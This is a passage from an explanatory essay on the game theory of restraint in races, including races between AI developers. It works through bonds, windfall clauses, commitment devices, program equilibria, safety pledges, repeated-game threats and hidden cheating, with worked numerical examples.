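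The third party needs no stake in the race. It can hold a bond from each rival, which is a deposit that the rival loses if it races. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bond of 2.5 from each rival has the same effect as a fine of 2.5. Jackson and Wilkie show that with a third party holding bonds, two players can support any efficient outcome that leaves both at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. Mutual restraint qualifies because it gives each rival 3, while mutual racing gives each 1. The result assumes that the bondholder makes no side deals, because a bondholder and one rival acting together could undo the other rival's commitment.

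A bond is easier to enforce than a fine because the money is already deposited, so nobody has to collect it from a rival unwilling to pay. The deposit must still be large enough to deter a breach. If whoever holds the deposit learns of only one breach in four, each rival must put up more than 8 to deter a gain of 2, and it cannot use that money while it is held.

Without a neutral holder, the rivals might exchange deposits directly, but each would be tempted to accuse the other falsely and keep the money. They can avoid this by exchanging assets as hostages, a term the economist Oliver Williamson used in 1983, if each asset is valuable to the side that gives it up and worthless to the side that holds it. The holder can still punish a breach by destroying the asset, but gains nothing from a false accusation.

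### Sharing the prize

Rivals can also agree in advance that the winner will share the prize. If the winner of a Tullock contest for a prize of 100 must give 40 to the loser, winning is worth only 20 more than losing. Each of two rivals then spends 5 instead of 25 and nets 45 on average instead of 25. If they split the prize equally, neither has any reason to spend.

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues made a proposal of this kind for AI, the windfall clause. Firms would pledge to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams that cut corners on safety. In that model, success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is enmity.

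Suppose that the winner donates a share τ of the prize, and that every firm values a donated prize at 1 − g. The number g is low if the firms like the causes that receive the money. Success is then worth 1 − τg to the winner and (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − g) to each of the others. The difference is (1 − τ)e, so a larger pledge leaves less to fight over. Firms choose their safety as if enmity had fallen from e to

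e(1 − τ)/(1 − τg).

Take two firms with enmity of 0.5, a capability ceiling of 2, and full knowledge of each other's capabilities once the race begins. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23% and each firm expects a payoff of 0.58. If g is 0.2 and the firms pledge half the prize, the risk falls to 13% and the expected payoff rises to 0.67. If they pledge all of it, neither gains by beating the other, so both choose complete safety and each expects 0.8. A full pledge gives each firm 1 − g, so both want to sign if g is below about 0.42.

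Firms gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. If enmity is 1, they will sign a full pledge as long as g is below 0.71. With five firms and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.67. A firm could then want the clause even if it would rather see a rival win than the money go to the chosen causes.

A leader may also want to sign after it knows it is ahead. Suppose it would have to run a 50% risk of disaster to stay ahead of the runner-up. If g is 0.2, a pledge of 56% of the prize reduces the runner-up's incentive to overtake enough for the leader to win with complete safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89. A leader far enough ahead to win with complete safety without a pledge has no reason to sign.

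Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to leave a clause they had agreed to early as they learned each other's capabilities, which they regard as evidence that the clause is credible. But this finding covers only the period before somebody wins. Once the winner has avoided a disaster, the pledge has served its purpose and only costs the winner money. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that a firm with such a windfall might even have the power to disrupt legal proceedings. It would then have a decisive lead, meaning that its rivals could no longer punish it. If firms expect the winner to refuse to pay, the clause won't make them more careful during the race.

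### Contracts that wait for the other signature

An ordinary contract can recreate the dilemma when rivals decide whether to sign. Suppose a rival who signs must pay a penalty of 2.5 if it races, whether or not the other signs. If both sign, both hold back. If only one signs, it holds back while the other races, and if neither signs, both race. The choice between signing and not signing therefore has the same payoffs as the choice between holding back and racing in the original game.

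An assurance contract avoids this by taking effect only if enough others sign. Bova and colleagues, drawing on Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) and Tabarrok (1998), use this design for the windfall clause, which would bind a firm only if all its competitors had joined. In the prisoner's dilemma, two rivals who sign such a contract each get 3. If only one signs, the contract doesn't take effect, both race and each gets 1. Signing therefore can no longer leave a rival worse off than not signing.

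Neither rival signing remains an equilibrium, though, because a rival that expects the other to refuse gets 1 whether or not it signs. An organiser could make signing the better choice by promising 0.1 to any rival that signs when the other refuses. Each rival would then get 3 instead of 1 by signing if the other signed, and 1.1 instead of 1 if the other refused. Both would sign, so the organiser would never have to pay. Someone would still have to collect the penalty of 2.5, since each rival would otherwise gain by signing and then racing.

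### Promises that depend on the other side

Players can also improve their results by giving up some of their options, as Thomas Schelling observed in the 1950s. A commitment device is an arrangement that removes or penalises a player's future options so that others believe the player's promise or threat. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a player who has an agent play the game under an instruction that nobody can reverse.

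A one-sided commitment to restraint doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma. If one rival commits to holding back, the other still does best by racing, which leaves the first with 0 instead of the 1 it would get by racing too. The same commitment works in the stag hunt, because the second rival then knows it can get 3 by holding back and only 2.5 by racing.

A conditional commitment can work in both games. Suppose the first rival binds itself to wait and then do whatever the second does. The second then gets 3 if it holds back and 1 if it races, so it holds back. The commitment must be binding, because once the second has held back, the first would gain 2 by racing.

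When rivals act simultaneously, promises that depend on each other's actions can be ambiguous or contradictory. If both rivals promise to match the other, mutual restraint and mutual racing would both keep the promises. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Two shops also cannot both keep a promise to charge 50 dollars less than the other. Kalai and colleagues solve this by having each player's commitment device respond to the other player's device instead of to the action that device produces.

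They illustrate the solution with a divorcing couple who face a prisoner's dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including an opponent who would have cooperated without a lawyer. Applied to the race, with a conditional device in place of the flexible lawyer, the first rival's payoffs are:

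| First rival's choice | Second uses the conditional device | Second always restrains | Second always races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional device | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Always restrain | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always race | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The conditional device is at least as good as the alternatives in every column, and better than both if the other rival uses it too. Two rivals can therefore hold back in a single round without threatening to race in later ones. But two rivals who always race are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by adopting the device alone.

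Kalai and colleagues prove a much more general result. In any two-player game with a finite number of choices, a rich enough set of commitment devices can support every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. Some of these payoffs require chance, as when rivals in a game of chicken toss a coin to decide who yields. The players can replace the coin by each sealing the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. One player yields if the numbers match, and the other yields if they differ. Either player can keep the odds even by picking at random.

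The theorem assumes that suitable devices exist, and Kalai and colleagues leave open which real arrangements would qualify. Contracts may qualify where courts enforce them, and talking beforehand helps the parties settle on the same contract. It also matters whether the other players can see a commitment. Kalai and colleagues cite an argument by Katz and Shapiro (1985) that a player who instructs an agent in secret cannot really change the equilibrium, although later work found exceptions.

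### Programs that read each other

Software can make a commitment visible. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. One program holds back if the other is an exact copy and races otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 3. A player that switches to any other program makes its opponent race, and so gets at most 1.

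This equilibrium is fragile. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out, if two people write slightly different versions of the program, the versions race against each other. One alternative is a program that holds back only if it can prove that its opponent will hold back. Two such programs hold back against each other.

*Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a simpler method. The program holds back immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation can start another, but eventually one holds back immediately and all the earlier ones copy it, so both rivals hold back. A rival that switches to a program that always races gets 5 one time in 20 and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.2 instead of 3. The method is harder to extend to three or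 more players, because each program then has to simulate at least two others and the simulations can multiply indefinitely.

Readable programs make restraint possible but do not guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that an equilibrium in fixed actions remains one when players submit programs, because the programs can ignore each other. Two programs that always race are therefore still in equilibrium. A program also commits its owner only if the owner cannot replace it after the other side has read it. Governments and firms do not run on code that others can inspect, so their nearest equivalents are mutually conditional promises and transparent institutions.

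Rivals may also need to disclose secrets, such as how strong they are, before they can settle on a good outcome. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that let players make disclosure conditional too. In some of its examples, players can reach an efficient outcome with these devices but not with unconditional disclosure alone.

### Voluntary safety pledges

Penalties can do harm if the enforcer misjudges which game the rivals are playing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares penalties for all risky development with penalties only for developers who break a promise to be safe.

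In their model, two developers work through a series of rounds towards a large prize. Whoever finishes first wins it, and they share it if they finish together. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but if it wins, a disaster destroys its gains with probability r. Apart from small costs and earnings along the way, the average payoffs per round are proportional to these figures:

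- both safe: 1/2 each
- unsafe against a safe rival: (1 − r)s
- safe against an unsafe rival: 0
- both unsafe: (1 − r)s/2 each

The developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when r is above 1 − 1/s. Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than work out their best replies. But safe behaviour spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour only if it earns more against an even mixture of the two, which requires r to be above 1 − 1/(3s).

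If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below a risk of 0.33, developers earn more when both are unsafe. Above 0.78, safe behaviour spreads without any help. Between the two, developers would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour tends to take over. The game is a prisoner's dilemma from 0.33 to about 0.67, and a stag hunt from there to 0.78.

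Two developers can agree beforehand to act safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. Some developers refuse and take risks openly, others refuse but act safely anyway, and others accept and then cheat. Those who accept sincerely act safely when the other developer also accepts, and take risks when it doesn't. Some sincere developers also punish cheats by slowing them down, which slows the punisher too.

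When risk is low, developers who take risks and refuse to pledge come to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, those who keep their pledges and punish cheats dominate. At higher risks, most developers act safely without a pledge. Sincere developers take risks against anyone who won't pledge, so refusing gives no advantage over them. The conditional device in the previous game works the same way.

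Without pledges, punishment is harder to get right. If it slows the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little, it suppresses risk-taking even in much of the low-risk range, where developers would earn more by taking risks. If it slows both equally, unsafe behaviour remains common in much of the middle range. Pledges improve both results, although some cheats survive when punishing slows the punisher that much. Han and colleagues find much the same pattern when an institution does the punishing.

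These results depend on partners noticing a breach and being able to punish it. In the main examples, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and it is not obvious how one firm could do that to another. Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts and damage to the cheat's reputation. The model also includes only the developers' earnings. In it, a disaster destroys the gains of the developer who caused it and harms nobody else, so risk-taking that is best for developers when the risk is low could still be bad for everyone else.

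### The rush to commit first

Commitment can also make a race worse. In the game of chicken where each side gets −2 if both race, a rival that visibly commits to racing gets 5, because the other side's best response is to yield. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If both commit before either sees what the other has done, both race and each gets −2.

The same problem can arise when rivals try to escape a prisoner's dilemma, because conditional devices can support unequal deals as well as equal ones. Suppose the first rival commits to racing unless the second agrees to a coin toss. On heads both will hold back, and on tails the first will race alone. The second expects 1.5 from accepting and 1 from refusing, so it accepts. The first then expects 4, which is more than the 3 it would get from an equal deal.

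If both rivals commit to demands of this kind, the demands are incompatible, so both race. Suppose a modest rival offers equal terms but will accept the other's demand if it has to. The payoffs are then:

| | Second rival is modest | Second rival demands more |
|---|---|---|
| **First rival is modest** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4 |
| **First rival demands more** | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of chicken. The rivals have a way out of the original dilemma, but now they compete over who benefits most from it.

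A rival can protect itself by committing to accept equal terms and to race against anyone who demands more. The other side then gets 1 if it demands more and 3 if it demands equal terms. But the other side has to see the commitment before it fixes its own demand, so even a rival that wants equal terms has reason to hurry. Committing early may also tie it to terms that look foolish once it knows more about the danger or the other side's strength. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a full theory should let players commit by degrees and see only part of each other's commitments. Rivals that can commit by degrees may discover that their demands conflict while they can still change them.

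## Can restraint last when no one outside enforces it?

Restraint can last without a court or regulator if the rivals will face each other again and a rival that breaks it would lose more later than it gains now. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rival that races while the other holds back gets 5 instead of 3 in that round. If the other then races in every later round, the first gets at most 1 instead of 3 each time. But this punishment works only while both rivals stay in the contest, and a race can leave one of them too far ahead for the other to punish.

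### How patient the rivals must be

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players. Suppose both rivals use a strategy called the grim trigger: hold back until anyone races, then race for ever. Holding back pays 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A breach pays 5 now and 1 in every later round. Restraint is therefore at least as good as a breach when

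3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and a breach is worth 14, so the agreement can hold. At 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and a breach is worth about 5.7, so the agreement fails.

The rivals must also be willing to carry out the threat. After a breach, each expects the other to race forever. Racing is then the best reply, since it brings 1 a round and holding back brings 0. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if nobody gains by departing from it at any point, including after a breach.

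The discount factor reflects both the players' patience and the chance that the contest will continue. If a rival values a payoff next round at 0.95 of the same payoff now, but sees a 10% chance that the contest will end first, its discount factor is 0.855. With the same patience, restraint fails if the chance of the contest ending is above about 47%.

The punishment does not have to last forever. If both rivals race for two rounds after a breach and then return to restraint, restraint can last only if δ is at least 0.62. One round of mutual racing is never enough, because the offender loses 2 in the next round, which is worth less than the 2 it gained immediately.

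Stricter agreements require more patient rivals. In the Tullock contest between two rivals for a prize of 100, the grim trigger can sustain a spending limit of 10 each when δ is at least 0.31. For a limit of 1, δ must be at least 0.57, and for a complete ban, at least 0.67. Rivals too impatient to keep a ban may still be able to keep a loose limit.

### The folk theorem

Repeated play can support mutual restraint, but it can also support many other outcomes. Game theorists call this the folk theorem because they knew it long before anyone published a proof. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If two players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. Kalai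 and colleagues' theorem has a similar conclusion but relies on commitment devices instead of patience.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival can always get at least 1 by racing. Patient rivals can therefore sustain mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3, but they can also sustain unequal deals. For example, both might hold back in odd rounds and only the first might race in even rounds, which gives them averages of 4 and 1.5.

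Racing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the rivals are. If one rival will always race whatever the other does, the other loses 1 each time it holds back and gets nothing in return. The folk theorem shows that restraint is possible, but not that rivals who are already racing will stop.

Suppose each rival must choose at the start between the grim trigger and always racing. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total payoffs are:

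| | Second uses the grim trigger | Second always races |
|---|---|---|
| **First uses the grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **First always races** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Repetition makes this a stag hunt, where restraint depends on trust rather than enforcement. The grim trigger is the better choice if the other rival is more than about 6% likely to use it too. For less patient rivals, with a discount factor of 0.6, the threshold is 50%. Patient rivals can risk testing each other because the loss from being exploited for one round is small compared with the gain from a long period of restraint.

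### When everyone knows the last round

If both rivals know that the contest will end after ten rounds, both will race in round ten, because nobody can punish a breach after that. Since they will race in round ten anyway, neither can deter a breach in round nine by threatening to race in the next round, so they race in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both race from the start.

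This argument requires each rival to be certain of the other's motives. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long but finite game, slight doubt about what the players want can restore almost all the outcomes of the folk theorem. Suppose a race between two rivals lasts 50 rounds and future payoffs count in full. The second rival would normally race throughout, but there is a small chance that it is committed to the grim trigger. If the second rival races, the first loses 1 by holding back in the first round. If the second is committed, both can hold back until the last round, and the first gains 98 more than it would by racing from the start. Holding back is worth trying if the chance of commitment is above about 1%, and racing from the start is then no longer an equilibrium.

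A fixed end is also less damaging if the rivals still have something to lose afterwards. Benoît and Krishna (1998) derive the folk theorems for finite and infinite games from a single model. Restraint depends on whether the closing rounds allow a serious threat. Suppose that after ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the rivals play two rounds of the stag hunt, in which a rival that races alone gets 2.5. They can choose between the stag hunt's two equilibria based on how the first ten rounds went. A rival that breaches in round ten gains 2 but, at a discount factor of 0.9, loses 3.4 over the next two rounds. Restraint can therefore hold until the end.

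### Threats that hurt the punisher

The grim trigger punishes the victim of a breach as heavily as the offender. At a discount factor of 0.9, racing forever is worth 10 to each rival, while returning to restraint is worth 30, so the victim gains by agreeing if the offender proposes a return. But if the rivals expect this, a breach brings 5 now and restraint from the next round on, for a total of 32. Complying brings only 30, so the threat no longer deters a breach.

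Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that threats to punish a breach by racing are credible when players can talk. If the players could agree on restraint at the start, they could presumably agree on it again after a breach. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the situations it could lead to is worse for both players than another. The grim trigger, which answers any breach with racing for ever, fails this test because both players would be better off under restraint.

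A one-sided punishment passes. Suppose that after a breach, the offender must hold back for one round while the victim races, and then both go back to restraint. At a discount factor of 0.9:

- The offender expects 29.3 from the breach and the penance together, so complying is better.
- Once caught, it expects 27 from accepting the penance and 25.3 from racing for one more round and then having to do the penance anyway.
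- The victim expects 32 from the penance and 30 from forgiving the offender at once, so it has no reason to forgive.

With these payoffs, a penance of one round works if δ is at least two thirds. A penance of two rounds lowers the requirement to 0.58, still above the 0.5 required for the grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin show that players in a prisoner's dilemma who are patient enough can sustain the full range of folk-theorem payoffs with punishments of this kind.

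Restraint is harder to sustain in other contests. Farrell and Maskin find that when two firms compete on price, a deal to share the monopoly profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets almost a third of it. To punish a cheat without hurting itself, the other firm must charge enough to make a profit, and the cheat can then undercut it. A firm with a small share of the deal could earn more by undercutting than by keeping to the deal. When firms compete on quantity instead, each needs only a little more than a ninth of the monopoly profit.

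In one of their examples, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, repetition achieves nothing once the players can renegotiate. But Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that almost every two-player game has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, later found an error in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired the proof with slightly stricter conditions. The one-round penance doesn't depend on that proof, because the payoffs above are enough to check it.

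A state that has cheated to gain an advantage may still refuse to hold back while its rival gains one. In the example, the state accepts this penance only because refusing would make it last longer.

### When a lead ends the punishment

So far, every round has offered the same choices and payoffs. Many races are different, because a rival that breaks an agreement may gain a decisive lead.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so that compliance is worth 30 and permanent mutual racing is worth 10. A breach earns 5 now. With probability w, it also wins the race outright, which gives the winner a position worth 100 in the next round. Otherwise both race for ever. The breach is then worth

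5 + 0.9 × (100w + 10(1 − w)) = 14 + 81w.

Cheating pays once this is above 30, that is, when w is above about 0.2, so about a one-in-five chance of escaping punishment is enough to break an agreement that would otherwise be very secure.

Greater patience hardly helps sustain restraint. If the winner's position is worth 100 because it yields 10 a round, patience raises the value of winning as well as the value of restraint. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold for w is 0.22, and no amount of patience raises it above two ninths. A very patient rival compares 3 a round from restraint with a gamble that yields either 10 or 1 a round, and how soon those payoffs begin makes little difference.

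Even a chance too small to make cheating worthwhile makes the agreement more fragile. Suppose w is 0.15, the loser of the race gets nothing, and two rivals who both race stay level. A rival choosing between the grim trigger and always racing must then be at least 38% confident that the other will use the grim trigger to prefer it, instead of 6%.

Penances don't solve this problem, since an outright winner has no reason to accept one. Reducing the value of winning helps. If the winner's position is worth 60 instead of 100, cheating is worthwhile only when w is above 0.36. A prize-sharing agreement could have this effect if the winner honoured it.

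### Two firms and a shared disaster

The danger of a race can also restrain the racers. With AI developers in mind, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when this danger would lead two profit-seeking firms to slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

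There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) may rise as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Racing makes a firm's profit grow at rate α, and its rival's racing reduces that growth by β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Development has no direct cost, and both firms discount future profits at rate r.

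Restraint here means developing at speed g, so that the technology advances exactly as fast as safety. Suppose both firms start at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. For each unit of current profit, the future is worth:

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both keep to the threshold
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Mutual restraint is worth more than mutual racing when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), the growth each firm gives up when both slow down. Below this cutoff, restraint cannot last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff from mutual racing by racing, whatever the other does.

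The second cutoff concerns a leader at the threshold whose rival always races. If the leader races too, its profit grows at α − β and it faces the hazard. If it slows to speed g, it avoids the hazard while the rival is behind, but its profit grows at only gα − β. Slowing therefore lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α, which is more than each firm loses when both slow down, because the rival's racing still reduces the leader's profit.

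In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is lasting restraint an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does. The table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, not on who broke an agreement earlier.

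### Why slowing down alone fails

If two firms are level and one always races, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down. The racing firm still takes the technology just as far above the threshold, so the slower firm faces the same danger and earns less. Only a firm in the lead can reduce the danger by itself, and only until its rival catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which is between the two cutoffs. The leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival has a capability of 0.1. The leader gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit if it races at once, and 0.340 if it stays at the threshold until the rival catches up and then races. Waiting is slightly worse because the safe interval is worth less to the leader than the lead it gives up.

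If the rival would also keep to the threshold after catching up, their formulas give the leader 0.370. Slowing down therefore benefits the leader only if it changes what the rival does next. In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind races until it is level, and the leader waits for it, sometimes after racing a little further. Once they are level at the threshold, both develop at speed g.

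Restraint also depends on where the firms start. Technology already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so firms that pause give up growth without immediately removing the danger. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged, two level firms will wait only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, they do better by racing forever.

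Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The racers then pull ahead of safety very slowly, so the danger also grows slowly.

### Threats in the same model

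Fudenberg and Koh also let the firms respond to past breaches. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, a grim trigger can sustain restraint whenever restraint is at least as good for each firm as mutual racing at every level of technology they will reach. This holds for a wide range of profit functions. The threat to race forever after a breach is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that always races.

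Unlike the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this model has no separate minimum discount factor, because each firm sees a breach immediately and responds before the other can profit from it. Patience still matters because, when the hazard rises during a race, patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part.

Farrell and Maskin's objection is especially serious here, because a firm that punishes a breach by racing forever exposes itself to the disaster. However, with the profit function above, the firms don't need this grim trigger. Restraint is an equilibrium under the same condition if, after a breach, the leader waits while the follower catches up.

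Strategies that depend on the past can also increase danger. If the hazard is constant and between the two cutoffs, and r + λ is less than α, both firms can earn more by taking turns racing than by keeping to the threshold. They accept some danger in return for faster growth. This could be much worse for everyone else, since the model includes only profits.

When the hazard is low, even these strategies may not help. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing for ever is the only outcome if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough. In the example with α = 2 and β = 1, this requires the discount rate and effective hazard to add up to more than 5. They also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any date when r is above α and g is above one half. The limit holds because a firm that pauses is partly protected by its rival's own wish to avoid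 the disaster.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

In another version, a firm's new technology stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time L before deployment, and it produces no profit or danger until it is deployed. A firm that starts racing in secret therefore gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. If both then race at full speed, the lead is permanent.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, the discount rate is 3 and the hazard is a constant 0.9. Restraint is worth 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh's formula for a secret breach becomes

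0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, the breach is worth 0.345. It becomes as good as restraint when L reaches about 0.61, which is therefore the longest lag at which the agreement survives. By then the cheat has a lead of 0.30, which makes its profits about 36% higher than they would be in an even race. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which restraint survives |
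|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

One unit of time is how long it takes the profits of two racing firms to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If this takes a year, the agreement survives a lag of about one month at a hazard of 0.6 and seven months at 0.9. The acceptable lag is therefore very sensitive to the hazard. These figures are not realistic estimates, though, because a discount rate of 3 a year would mean the firms value a profit one year away at only 5% of a profit today.

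At a hazard of 1 or more, each firm would keep to the threshold even if it could race undetected. But racing from the start is also a Nash equilibrium for the two firms at every positive lag and every hazard, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Firms could do this by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research. This would shorten the lag, so the agreement could survive at lower levels of danger.

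### What the result depends on

The model has only two firms, and the more advanced one determines the danger. A third firm that always raced would bring the danger back even if the other two kept to the threshold.

Another assumption is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, which is a strong assumption if safety research needs access to the latest technology. If slowing down also reduced g from 0.5 to 0.2, then with a constant hazard the cutoffs would rise to 0.8 and 1.6. Restraint would then fail at a hazard of 0.6, although it is possible at that hazard in the original example.

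The firms in the model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm a disaster does to society. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that fears domination by its rival may value a lead for reasons that the profit function doesn't capture.

Surprisingly, stronger rivalry reduces the lower cutoff in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If β rises from 1 to 1.9 while α stays at 2, the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because racing together then brings almost no growth. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more enmity makes the race more dangerous, because the winner takes the prize. Nobody wins outright in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so a firm that falls behind can keep developing, earning and responding to its rival. If a secret breach also had a substantial chance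 of ending the contest in the cheat's favour, cheating could be worthwhile at much shorter lags than those in the table.

Finally, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and both know how likely it is. If one firm expected to survive the disaster, or thought the danger was below the lower cutoff, it would have less reason to hold back, and its rival could not rely on it to do so.

### Stopping for good

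*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which two firms advance at the same speed until each stops permanently. Developing the technology is dangerous but having it is not, so the danger ends when both firms stop.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race always ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop if it thought its rival had just stopped too. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and also prefer to stop. The firms may already have gone too far by then. With the profit function above and a hazard proportional to capability, they stop when the hazard reaches α, or 2 in the example. If they could agree in advance to stop together, they would stop at α − β, or 1, so competition takes the technology twice as far.

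If each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a long enough delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops, and disaster is then certain. If the delay is shorter, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh then consider firms that would each stop at once if the other did too, but now each suspects the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, both stopping at once and racing until disaster are equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

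Faster detection doesn't always help when trust is intermediate. A firm can then lose so little by waiting for the other to stop first that neither is willing to stop immediately. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is even faster.

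## What if cheating is hard to see?

An agreement can survive hidden cheating, but restraint becomes harder and more burdensome to sustain. The previous section mostly described threats in which a rival notices a breach within one round and responds in the next. Real rivals may notice a breach years later, or mistake an accident for one. Inspections help with both problems, but they cost money and can reveal secrets that a state relies on for its defence.

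### Late discovery

Suppose a cheat can race for k rounds before the other side finds out and starts racing too. (The victim can't tell from its own payoff, perhaps because secretly built weapons do no harm until somebody uses them.) The cheat gets 5 in each of those k rounds and 1 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 0.5. With a lag of one round, this is the ordinary condition for the grim trigger. At a discount factor of 0.9, δ^6 is 0.53 and δ^7 is 0.48, so the agreement survives a lag of six rounds but not seven.

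| Discount factor | Longest lag at which restraint survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 6 rounds |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds |

If a cheater can race alone for k rounds before rivals notice and race forever after, mutual restraint holds in a prisoner's dilemma only when δ^k is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Here δ is the discount factor, and T, R and P are a racer's payoffs per round from racing alone, from mutual restraint and from everyone racing. With R = 3, P = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, rivals could tolerate a lag of six rounds if T were 5, and ten if T were 4.

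Discovery may also depend on luck. Suppose each round of cheating has a probability q of being discovered when the round ends. Restraint then holds if q is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is one in nine at a discount factor of 0.9. At that rate a persistent cheat goes undiscovered for nine rounds on average, yet a fixed lag of nine rounds would break the agreement. Random discovery deters more because the cheat discounts later gains, so the chance of lasting twenty rounds doesn't make up for the risk of being caught after one or two.

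These figures assume that the cheat gains no lasting advantage while it is hidden, but it does gain one in Fudenberg and Koh's version with a deployment lag.

### When honest partners set off the alarm

Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, study a cartel whose members must enforce their own agreement. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so a low price could mean either that another firm has sold more than agreed or that customers are buying less. When the price falls low enough, the firms compete freely for a while and then return to the agreement.

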